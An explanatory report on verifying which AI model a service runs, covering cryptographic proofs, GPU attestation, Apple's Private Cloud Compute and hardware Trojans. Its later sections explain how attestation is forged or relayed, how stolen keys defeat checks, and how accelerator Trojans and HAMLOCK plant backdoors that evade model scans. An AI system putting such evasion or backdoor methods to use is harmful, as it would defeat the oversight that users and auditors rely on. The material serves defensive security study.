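For some tasks, it doesn't matter which model wrote the answer. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system returns an answer with a proof that it follows a published rule. Suppose the rule sets a tax of 20% on income above 10,000. The tax on an income of 30,000 is then 4,000, and a proof that this calculation follows the rule is equally valid whether it came from a frontier model, a cheaper substitute or an accountant. As with proof-carrying code, the user checks what was delivered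 and doesn't need to verify what produced it.

Avni and colleagues add a record for later disputes. Before acting on an answer, the person or company responsible for it has a separate program validate the proof. They then enter a commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the validating program in a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. They reveal the proof only if an auditor asks for it. The record prevents them from later claiming to have relied on a different answer or proof.

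The three worked examples concern tax, self-driving cars and recommendations. The method requires a rule that a computer can decide, so it excludes ordinary prose. Avni and colleagues also leave open whether the inputs are genuine and whether the rule is the right one. For example, a false income would produce an incorrect tax bill with a valid proof.

An inference proof works for any text, including prose, but establishes only which model the text came from. The proof is valid even if the model's answer is dangerous. Proof-carrying output is the better choice when someone can write down what a good answer is. Nobody can yet do that for a chatbot's medical advice, so users have to rely on what they know about the model.

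### Answers without proofs, and the trusted base

A proof covers only the answer it comes with, so a company could use a cheaper model whenever nobody asks for a proof. If the company has to sign each answer, users can later demand proofs for a random sample. A company that cheated on one answer in ten would have only about a 4% chance of passing thirty of these checks.

For this to work, a refusal to prove an answer has to count as a failure. Sable complicates this because its integer model is undefined for inputs that push certain intermediate values out of range, so even an honest company couldn't prove those answers. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. When the weights are public, anyone can check whether a refusal was justified.

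The trusted base no longer includes the company or its machines, but it still includes the user's own computer, the checking program, the security of the hash function and the program that splits text into tokens. The user also needs the correct commitment and a hash of the lookup tables and other constants. These mustn't come from the server, which could otherwise substitute its own tables and change the model without changing the weights. Anyone can recompute both values for an open model, but users of a closed one depend on somebody to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. An auditor's signature on a test result would only partly do this.

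Solberg estimates a forger's chance of success at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, but this figure assumes that the software follows the design, and the checker is far more complicated than a 300-line program for retracing logical steps. Solberg corrupted each message of a proof in turn, and the checker rejected every altered version. Solberg also forged a step by letting a number wrap around. The checker rejected the forgery but accepted it after Solberg removed a limit on the size of one number, so a single forgotten limit could undo the guarantee. Anthropic has proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but has only tested the programs that implement it.

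### Cheaper checks by recomputation

A checker who has the weights can run the model again. Different machines may round numbers differently, so the checker has to distinguish rounding from cheating. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fingerprint of the numbers inside the network. The company stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens it generates. The checker runs the finished reply through the model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small differences. Checking is faster than generating the reply because the model can process all the tokens at once. In the experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

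*DiFR* introduces Token-DiFR, a method that compares the tokens themselves. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2, and the seed produces the random number 0.62. Numbers below 0.5 select "yes" and numbers from 0.5 to 0.8 select "no", so the model outputs "no". A more coarsely quantized version might give "yes" a probability of 0.64, and the same random number would select "yes". Rounding moves these boundaries very little, so an honest company's tokens rarely differ from the checker's. A substitute model's tokens differ more often, and the evidence accumulates over a long reply.

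These methods detect the substitutions a company would be most tempted to make, and they need only a tiny fraction of the computation that a proof does. But perfect detection in experiments is weaker than a bound on every possible forgery, because an operator who knows how the comparison works might design a substitute that stays within the tolerance.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* makes a similar trade. In its protocol, the prover commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals those along randomly chosen paths through the network. On the 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. The protocol's security depends on the assumption, supported by experiments, that a different model would produce clearly different numbers along such paths. The proof must also reveal the weights on each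 path.

As Song points out, fingerprints and repeated runs work only for a checker who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed. They suit open models, or an inspector whom the company trusts with its secrets. The user of a closed chatbot has none of the three, so must rely on either a zero-knowledge proof, which takes many times as much computation as the answer, or attestation, which is much faster but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

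## Attesting which model runs on a confidential GPU

Attestation replaces the proof of a calculation with a signed statement from the machine that performed it. Nvidia offers this on its data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation (including the H100), as part of confidential computing. This feature is supposed to let customers run a model on somebody else's machine while preventing the operator from reading or altering the work.

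A GPU can't provide this alone, because a CPU sends it data and commands. Nvidia's scheme therefore also needs a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the other software on the computer. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software can't access. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The virtual machine and the GPU set up further keys to encrypt the data they exchange. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its own memory and its links to other GPUs unencrypted, while the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

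### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Nvidia publishes little about how the GPU's part works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together by intercepting the exchanges between an H100 and its drivers. The chain of trust has five parts:

1. **Device key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each GPU has a different key, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
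2. **Key certificate.** Nvidia signs a statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. A chain of such statements leads back to a root key that Nvidia controls.
3. **Measured boot.** Unchangeable code on the chip starts first and checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The GPU also hashes firmware and combines the result with its fused secret to make an attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.
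4. **Signed report.** The GPU fills in 64 records, each with a hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It adds the driver and firmware versions and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. **Reference values.** A verifier program in the virtual machine downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. It also asks Nvidia whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

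The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. But Nvidia makes the keys, signs the certificates, writes the firmware and publishes the reference values, so the client has to trust Nvidia at every step.

Outsiders can't fully check the parts that Nvidia keeps secret. Gu and colleagues found that confidential mode hid nearly all of the H100's control registers from the operator, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what they all do. The operator could also make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip some commands, because the encryption covered the commands' contents but not the information used to queue them. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

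### Identity without a stored key

Someone who opens a chip may be able to read a key from its fuses. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing the key by deriving it from tiny differences between chips. A common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Slight variations in manufacturing make most cells tend to repeat their value each time, and the pattern of values differs even between chips of the same design.

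A few cells come out differently at each start, so the chip needs error correction. Suppose three cells read 101 at the factory and must encode a key bit of 1, written as 111. The chip compares the two patterns and stores 010, which marks the position where they differ. At a later start the third cell flips and the cells read 100. The chip reverses the bit at the marked position to get 110, and the majority is still 1. The chip can store the correction pattern openly, because it fits a key bit of 0 (from cells reading 010) just as well as a key bit of 1. Real designs use many more cells and better codes.

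A chip with a PUF still needs a key certificate, so the manufacturer has to record and sign each chip's public key. The PUF also only identifies the chip, and a chip with a hardware Trojan still has a working PUF. Once the chip has derived the key and started using it, an attacker may be able to steal it like any other key.

### The model is missing from the standard report

Nvidia's attestation report covers firmware, configuration and the driver, but not the AI model. The GPU treats the model's weights as ordinary data. By default, the CPU's report doesn't cover the model either, because it covers the software the virtual machine started with, and the weights are usually loaded later.

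The software in the virtual machine therefore has to hash the model file when it loads it. It can then have the CPU include that hash in the report, which has a small field for data that the software chooses. A client who receives the report relies on the CPU to identify the software and on the software to identify the model. Malicious software can supply the hash of one model and run another, and the CPU will still sign the report.

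This leaves the operator to choose the software, decide whether it measures the model, and give outsiders enough information to recognise the measurements. Somebody also has to read the software's source code and confirm that it compiles to the program in the report. Public logs of software, such as the one Apple keeps for its cloud AI service, make this easier.

### Binding a certificate to one connection

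Suppose the hospital sends patients' readings to a remote service that runs the infusion pump's network. The network's safety certificate contains the hashes of four files, shortened here to four characters:

- the specification, 5e07
- the model, a41c
- the runtime, 7b92, which is the software that loads the model and does the arithmetic
- the proof checker, 3d58

The hospital obtains the checker, confirms its hash and runs it on the certificate. It has to do this only once per certificate, but it goes through the following steps each time it connects:

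1. The hospital's computer sends a fresh random number, too long for anyone to guess.
2. The virtual machine creates a new key pair for the connection. It also obtains the GPU's report and checks it.
3. The virtual machine asks the CPU for a report. The report includes the CPU's measurement of the runtime, 7b92, and a hash that combines the random number, the model's hash and the connection's public key.
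4. The hospital's computer checks the signature and the key certificates. It then compares the report with the certificate, with the number it sent, and with the key that the connection is actually using. It sends patient data only if everything matches.

Each of these values prevents a different kind of cheating.

| What the operator might try | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Replaying last week's report, from when the right model was running | Random number |
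| Going back to an older model | Model hash, compared with the current certificate |
| Showing this certificate while running another model | Model hash |
| Running the right weights with different arithmetic | Runtime measurement |
| Substituting a certificate for a weaker property | Specification hash |
| Supplying a checker that accepts any proof | Checker hash |
| Relaying the request to an honest machine to get a report, then answering from another | Connection key |

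Rollback is the easiest of these to overlook. The older model may have its own valid certificate, and the device would report the older model's correct hash in response to a fresh random number. The hospital can reject the older model only if it knows a41c is the current version, for example from a signed list with an expiry date. The same applies to old firmware with known flaws.

Relaying is harder to prevent. An operator could keep one honest machine to produce reports and serve customers from a cheaper one. The honest machine's report would have the right number and hashes, but it would also contain the public half of that machine's connection key. The cheaper machine doesn't have the private half, so it would have to connect with a different key, and the hospital would notice that this key doesn't match the one in the report.

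This works only while the private key stays inside the honest machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that stolen reusable keys allow relaying in some existing designs, and proposes attesting the key material created for the current connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None of them prevented relay attacks in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The affected products already in use include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

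### What a signature on the model adds

The hospital still needs to know that a41c is the model it thinks it is. The developer can confirm this through model signing, which means putting a digital signature on the hashes of the model's files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this that works with models of any format and size. People from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer led the project, which belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF has since published the signature format as a standard.

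In the hospital's protocol, the signature confirms that the developer released a41c, the reference value that the hospital can then look for in the report. But a signature doesn't prove any safety property, and the signature on last year's model remains valid, so signing alone doesn't prevent rollback to it. Signatures also cover only stored files. Sharif points out in a draft proposal for an internet standard that they don't extend to a running model's outputs, and that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular version of the model and its training data.

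### Running a safety test inside protected hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that ties each output to a model, but not to the model's training data. It is meant to let an auditor test a developer's model when neither trusts the other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.

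Both sides send their files, encrypted, to a protected virtual machine whose software they have checked. The machine runs the tests, returns one overall score, and publishes an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. When a user later connects to the service, another protected machine loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the audit, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

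The developer can also compress a large model inside protected hardware and publish attested hashes of both versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then have the small version audited and deploy the large one. This is the weakest part of the design, because the attestation proves that one model came from the other but not that they behave alike, and compression can change a model's answers.

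The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in a 4-bit format on Amazon's protected CPU hardware. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. For comparison, they ran an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU.

| | Protected CPU | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
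| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The protected version therefore cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Most of that difference came from using a CPU, which cost about 22 times as much as the GPU even without protection. Protection roughly doubled the price, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using confidential GPUs might reduce the total overhead to about a factor of five.

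### The cost on current GPUs

More recent measurements suggest that the overhead can be much lower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with and without confidential computing. For a model with 229 billion parameters, confidential computing reduced output by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, because the GPUs had to encrypt a lot of traffic between them.

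With unsuitable software, confidential mode added 30 to 40% overhead to running a model. Each command to the GPU took about 16 millionths of a second, compared with 3.5 normally. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands, the difference fell to 4%.

Asad and Grunseid don't work for Nvidia, but their employer, Confidential.ai, may also benefit from low figures. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, but these steps happen once per connection or less often. Including them is therefore unlikely to change the comparison with zero-knowledge proofs, since proving a reply with Sable takes at least 41 times as long as computing it.

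### Physical attacks since 2025

Attestation takes little computation because the client trusts the chips to keep their secrets. Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks that defeat the chips' protections with an inexpensive device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. Two affect servers with DDR4 memory, and two affect servers with the newer DDR5. SGX, in the table below, is an Intel technology that protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines.

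| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | about $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory, attestation |
| WireTap | 2025 | up to $1,000 | SGX, DDR4 | Secrecy of memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Secrecy of memory, including Intel attestation keys |
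| DDRop | 2026 | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | On TDX, secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation |

Keysight (2025) emphasises that WireTap and Battering RAM needed neither a software bug nor an exotic laboratory. The researchers behind Battering RAM say on their website that their device passes all the trust checks when the machine starts (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A DDRop attacker needs one brief visit to install a device and does everything else through software. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's operating system or similar software, which an operator already has.

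In *TEE.fail*, the attack with the most direct consequences for AI, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An operator with such a key can sign any report on any computer. In the hospital's protocol, the operator could forge a report containing the hospital's random number, the hashes from the certificate and the connection key of an unprotected machine, and every comparison would succeed. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

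Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads with no protection. They presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, so they didn't have to extract a key from a GPU. Software in the virtual machine normally checks the GPU, but when the CPU report is forged, a verifier can't establish that this software is trustworthy.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without stealing a key. They made a genuine Intel processor sign a report with a false measurement, so that a virtual machine with a backdoor passed for a trusted one. Revoking stolen keys would not stop this attack, which had more limited effects on AMD processors.

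### The manufacturers' position

Intel says it does not promise that its memory encryption will prevent attacks of this kind, and that customers should find out how well a machine is physically protected before trusting it. It declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws, and it kept the same position after TEE.fail (Intel, 2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

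A software update wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel recommends a stronger mode, available on its newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say that even in this mode, operators could forge the measurement of a virtual machine they had launched themselves.

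The companies treat software-only attacks differently. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one from 2026 that let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory and forge AMD attestation reports. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability and issued firmware updates, so a client can refuse reports from machines with the old firmware. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* presented another software-only attack that forged AMD's reports, so up-to-date firmware reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

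Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or other customers. The cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if its technicians were caught stealing keys. But this exclusion fits poorly with a central purpose of confidential computing, which is to protect customers from the cloud company itself. It also fits poorly with the threat model of Nvidia's scheme. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker may have physical access to the server, and only sophisticated attacks, such as opening the GPU's package, are out of scope. Yet the GPU depends on a CPU whose maker excludes much simpler attacks.

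### When the owner is the party under inspection

A client who uses a safety certificate often wants to check up on the machine's owner. An AI company that runs models in its own data centre has physical access, skilled engineers, control of all the software and as much time as it needs. If it wanted to serve a cheaper or more dangerous model than the certified one, the cost of the equipment needed to tamper with the machine would not deter it.

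The company could attach a device to one server, steal a key, remove the device and use the key to sign reports for many machines. An inspector who arrived later would find nothing attached, and an inspection at the factory would miss a device that the owner installs afterwards. This supports the sceptics' demand for continuous physical inspection, at least with today's processors. However, Intel's key certificates tie each key to a chip's identity number, so an inspector who collected reports from many users might notice a single chip apparently doing the work of hundreds. The company could make this harder to notice by stealing more keys.

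Several proposals try to establish who has physical control of a machine. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation that manages a server signs the identity number of its processor. A client checks this signature along with the usual attestation report, which adds about five milliseconds. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere then doesn't help an attacker, because the organisation hasn't signed that machine's identity number. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors.

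These schemes assume the organisation is trustworthy. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If an AI company rents space in a neutral data centre, the data centre's signature would be useful evidence about the company, provided the company's staff couldn't access the servers. The company's signature about its own servers would add almost nothing, because the company is the party under inspection.

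An inspector who can't rely on a neutral host could require enclosures that erase a machine's keys when someone opens them. The inspector could also combine attestation for every answer with random spot checks by zero-knowledge proof, because a stolen attestation key doesn't help anyone forge those proofs.

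## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its public log

Many iPhone owners already use a protocol much like the hospital's without knowing it. When a request to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, is too demanding for the phone, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service Apple launched in 2024. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that proofreading a text runs on the device but summarising an email doesn't. The software routes requests in the background, and users can't restrict Apple Intelligence to the device.

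An Apple device checks the report from a Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server against a public log of the software releases that PCC servers may run, rather than against the hashes in a safety certificate, as the hospital did. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service, Apple promised that outsiders could inspect every release, that servers would keep no personal data after answering, and that its own staff could not bypass these rules.

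### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email.

1. The phone already holds a batch of single-use tokens, which show that it may use the service but not whose phone it is.
2. A load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, proposes a few that are probably free. It has no information that identifies the user.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation, which includes measurements of all its code, and its key certificate from Apple.
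4. The phone looks for those measurements in the public log and rejects any server whose release isn't there.
5. The phone encrypts the email so that only the remaining servers can read it. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
6. One server decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Anything left on its disk becomes unreadable when it restarts, because its security processor, the Secure Enclave, then chooses new encryption keys.

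The phone encrypts the email directly to the keys of the servers it has just checked, so the relay attacks that worked on other services should fail here.

The tokens depend on blind signatures, which work as follows with the small RSA key from earlier (public key 33 and 3, private key 7). Suppose the phone needs Apple's signature on the number 4. It picks a secret number, 2, cubes it to get 8, and sends Apple 4 × 8 = 32. Apple computes 32⁷, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which is again 32. The phone divides this by 2 and gets 16, the correct signature on 4. When the phone later presents 4 and 16, Apple can check the signature but can't tell which phone requested it, because it received only 32.

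This anonymity also makes it harder to run one model for auditors and a cheaper one for everyone else, because the operator can't tell which requests come from auditors unless the text of a request reveals it.

### How the log exposes a secret substitution

The log is a Merkle tree to which Apple can only add entries. Suppose it contains four releases and its root is h₁₂₃₄. Apple adds two more, hashes them together to get h₅₆, and hashes h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆ to get the new root. Anyone who kept the old root needs only h₅₆ to confirm that the new log still contains the first four releases unchanged. If Apple had deleted or altered the second release, the left branch of the tree would no longer hash to h₁₂₃₄, and nobody could feasibly find an h₅₆ that produced the new root when hashed with h₁₂₃₄.

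Suppose Apple, or someone who controlled its signing keys, wanted PCC servers to run a version that secretly copied emails. If they left that version out of the log, phones would not send data to servers running it. If they added it, the entry would be permanent, and Apple has promised to publish the software behind each entry. Researchers could compare the published file with its entry and look for the code that copies emails. An entry whose file was never published would also be suspicious.

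However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release, or less if the relevant software updates come out sooner. A malicious release could therefore handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

Apple could also try to keep two logs, one with the malicious release for the phones it wanted to deceive and one without it for researchers. Each log would pass every consistency check. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that catching this requires somebody besides the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. They would only have to compare the roots, which are short hashes. Apple prohibits the website certificate logs its devices rely on from presenting conflicting versions to different parties. According to Dittmar and colleagues, users can review a record of PCC's software on their own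 devices, so they have something to compare.

### What outsiders can run, and what they have found

Apple publishes the software images for production servers and part of the security-critical source code. It also provides a Virtual Research Environment, which starts a slightly modified Private Cloud Compute server as a virtual machine on a Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that researchers can use Apple's tools to check the log's consistency and run the model, and that rewards for finding flaws range from $50,000 to $1 million.

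Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server at startup. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full system privileges and redirect operational data about requests to another computer. The researcher who found the flaw received $150,000 and used the Virtual Research Environment to find it, which is a good argument for publishing the software. But a server with this flaw would still have correctly attested that it was running a listed release. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a software company's blog post, reports that Apple has fixed the flaw and that attestation doesn't cover the configuration involved.

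Dittmar and colleagues studied the other end of the connection. They took apart the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the PCC protocol. They then altered the tokens on their own machines to see what the service would accept:

- Single-use tokens worked between two and five times.
- Apple's documentation says that the service checks whether a single-use token came from the device's long-term token, but tokens from two different Macs worked together.
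- The published source code checks the signature on the long-term token, but the service accepted one whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros.

None of this revealed anyone's requests, and the researchers still needed a valid single-use token each time. The third result matters most for a safety proof because it shows that the running service can differ from its published source code. The check exists in the code but appears to be switched off. A proof could correctly show that the published code rejects forged long-term tokens, even though the running service accepts them.

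Researchers can't settle such questions by compiling the source code, because Apple publishes only part of it and the builds aren't reproducible. A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the source and get exactly the bytes whose hash is in the log. Researchers instead have to work from machine code, which is harder to follow because Apple has removed the function names.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC's answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This fits Apple's promise to delete requests, but it is weak evidence, since a server could store them without using them in its answers.

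### Matching each server to its design

Apple also has a procedure for the part of the portability problem that software can't solve, which is whether the physical server is the one Apple designed. For servers built on its own chips, Apple describes the procedure as follows:

1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
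3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources. An outside observer with no affiliation to Apple monitors the process.
4. If the server passes, Apple issues a key certificate for keys tied to its Secure Enclave. Users' devices won't send data to a server without one.

According to Apple (2026), members of three separate Apple teams must take part in the ceremony where an offline system signs the certificates, sometimes for thousands of servers. A program runs five checks on each server, and the server must pass all of them. The program looks up the server's measurements in the log and confirms that the signing hardware hasn't issued certificates outside these ceremonies. Staff can have the program list the queries behind a check, then repeat those queries by hand.

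An outside auditor hired by Apple concluded that the controls on this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit doesn't cover the integrity of the AI service or physical security at the data centres where Apple rents space. For physical security at those sites, Apple relies on audits supplied by their operators.

Apple performs the checks, and an observer and an auditor can vouch for parts of them. A user can verify only that the server has the resulting certificate. The factory images could reveal an extra chip on a circuit board, but a user can't examine them, and they wouldn't normally reveal a Trojan inside a chip.

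This procedure is close to the single factory inspection suggested earlier as an alternative to continuous inspection. But Apple assumes that, despite its seals, a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data that a server is processing.

Apple makes it hard for an attacker to target a particular person. If there were 1,000 servers and phones encrypted each request for ten of them, an attacker who compromised one server could read about 1% of requests but couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it. To read most of the traffic, the attacker would have to compromise many servers and would be more likely to get caught.

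That protects users from thieves and rogue employees, but much less from Apple as a whole. Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers, approves the software and writes the iPhone software that does the checks. If Apple certified a server that had never passed an inspection, users' devices would accept the certificate, and only the observer or the auditor might notice.

### The extension to Google's data centres

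In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres, for AI tasks that need larger models. These servers use Intel's TDX, one of the protections that TEE.fail and DDRop defeated with inexpensive equipment.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures that should make such attacks harder. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so a key stolen from a machine outside the service should be useless. For components that could leak users' data, attestation also depends on at least two independent vendors, so a forger with a stolen Intel key would still have to defeat a second company's protections. These measures improve on relying on Intel alone, but they don't rule out tampering with a server already in the ledger.

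Apple said it would add the full set of protections gradually during a preview period that summer. It also promised to publish the software for these servers and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, so they could test real hardware as well as a virtual machine.

### What a listed release can still do

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested how much a client can conclude from attestation and a log. They built a small imitation of Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to process a photograph and certify that it came from a real iPhone camera. Their imitation had two versions of a program that resizes photographs. Both versions were in the log, and the client accepted both. The two versions returned byte-for-byte identical files for 27 photographs.

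The second version also kept a gradient, which is the list of adjustments a neural network would make to learn from the photograph. Husain and Nguyen used this gradient, which was about 48 KB, to almost perfectly reconstruct the 64 × 64 pixel image that the network had received.

This is possible because the adjustment to each weight in a network's first layer is proportional to the input it multiplies. Suppose two pixels have the values 3 and 5, and training produces an error signal of 2 for one unit. The gradient is then 6 and 10 for the unit's two weights and 2 for its bias, the constant that the unit adds. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the pixel values, 3 and 5.

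The experiment shows that a program can be in the log, return the right answer and still keep private data. It doesn't show that Apple does this, and Husain and Nguyen make no such claim. In the real service, researchers who examined the published program might find the extra code, and PCC restricts what a server can store or send out. But those safeguards depend on someone studying the software, because the client can't learn what a program does from its hash.

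The log lets a user confirm that a server runs an approved release, but approval doesn't mean that anyone has proved anything about the model, including that it is safe. Outsiders even have limited ways to tell whether the model has changed. Dittmar and colleagues couldn't examine it directly, so they repeated selected questions and concluded that it had stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026.

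Each log entry could also include the hash of the model and the hash of a safety certificate or an attested audit, and users' devices could reject any release without a certificate or audit. The check would add hardly any work for a phone. For now, though, the entry for a large language model could point only to test results.

### Comparable systems

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that publicly logs its policy for using data as well as its software. The policy specifies which programs may process users' data and with what configuration. Before a user's device encrypts data with a key from a program running in protected hardware, it checks that both the program and the policy are in the log. The builds are reproducible from open source code, so a hidden learning step like the one in Husain and Nguyen's experiment would have to appear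 in code that anyone could read. An observer might still learn something from the length of the encrypted data or the timing of the processing.

Google's Private AI Compute is a closer counterpart to PCC, because it also runs AI models for consumers in the cloud. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google wants to store a memory on its servers so that an assistant can continue on another device where the user left off. Apple's rule that servers keep nothing after answering would forbid this. A PCC user needs to trust only the releases in the log when the request is sent. With a stored memory, the user would also have to trust every later release that could decrypt it, which nobody can inspect in advance.

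## An accelerator that alters a model after it was checked

The hospital's computer and the iPhone both rely on measurements of what a server has loaded. Those measurements don't cover what happens when the software passes the model to the chip that runs it. An AI accelerator usually can't hold a whole model, so the software streams the parameters into it piece by piece while the network is running. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) showed that a hardware Trojan in the accelerator can replace a few parameters as they arrive. The model file is unchanged, so its hash, its signature and any certificate about it remain valid even though the accelerator runs an altered model.

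Warnecke and colleagues credit the idea to two groups who proposed Trojans against neural networks in 2018. Many later attacks required the attacker to know the model when the chip was made, but attackers rarely do, because companies build accelerators to run models that don't exist yet. The 2023 Trojan instead stays dormant until someone loads it with replacement parameters for a particular model.

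### Thirty parameters and a stop sign

The experiment used the Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator design, on an FPGA board to run a network that recognises German traffic signs. The goal was to make the system read a stop sign as "right of way" whenever a certain patch covering 6.25% of the image appeared.

In such an attack, someone first adds the circuit during design or manufacture. Later, someone with access to the finished car, perhaps in a workshop or through a remote update, obtains the model, works out which parameters to change, and loads the new values.

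Replacing 30 parameters was enough to make the system misread 78.15% of the stop signs with the patch. Replacing more raised the rate to about 83%. The paper describes 30 as 0.069% of the parameters, which is consistent with counting only the network's last layer, which has about 44,000. The whole network has millions, so 30 is a far smaller share of it. The Trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and added no delay.

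An accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the Trojan. The original network classified 97.43% of the test images correctly. Converting it to the accelerator's 8-bit numbers reduced this to 94.49%, and accuracy stayed at about 94% with the Trojan active. A buyer who noticed the drop would have rightly attributed it to the conversion.

Warnecke and colleagues took a shortcut in their demonstration by loading the replacement parameters with a new bitstream, which is possible only on an FPGA. They argue that the attack would also work on chips with fixed circuits, including Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture, but they didn't have such a chip made.

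### What researchers have shown since

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the attack between the model and the chip. The manufacturer slightly changes the model so that a few units give unusually high values when a trigger appears in the image. Hidden circuits in the chip detect those values and change the model's final scores. The altered model still correctly classifies images with the trigger when run in software, so a proof that it does could be sound. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, two programs that scan models for backdoors found nothing.

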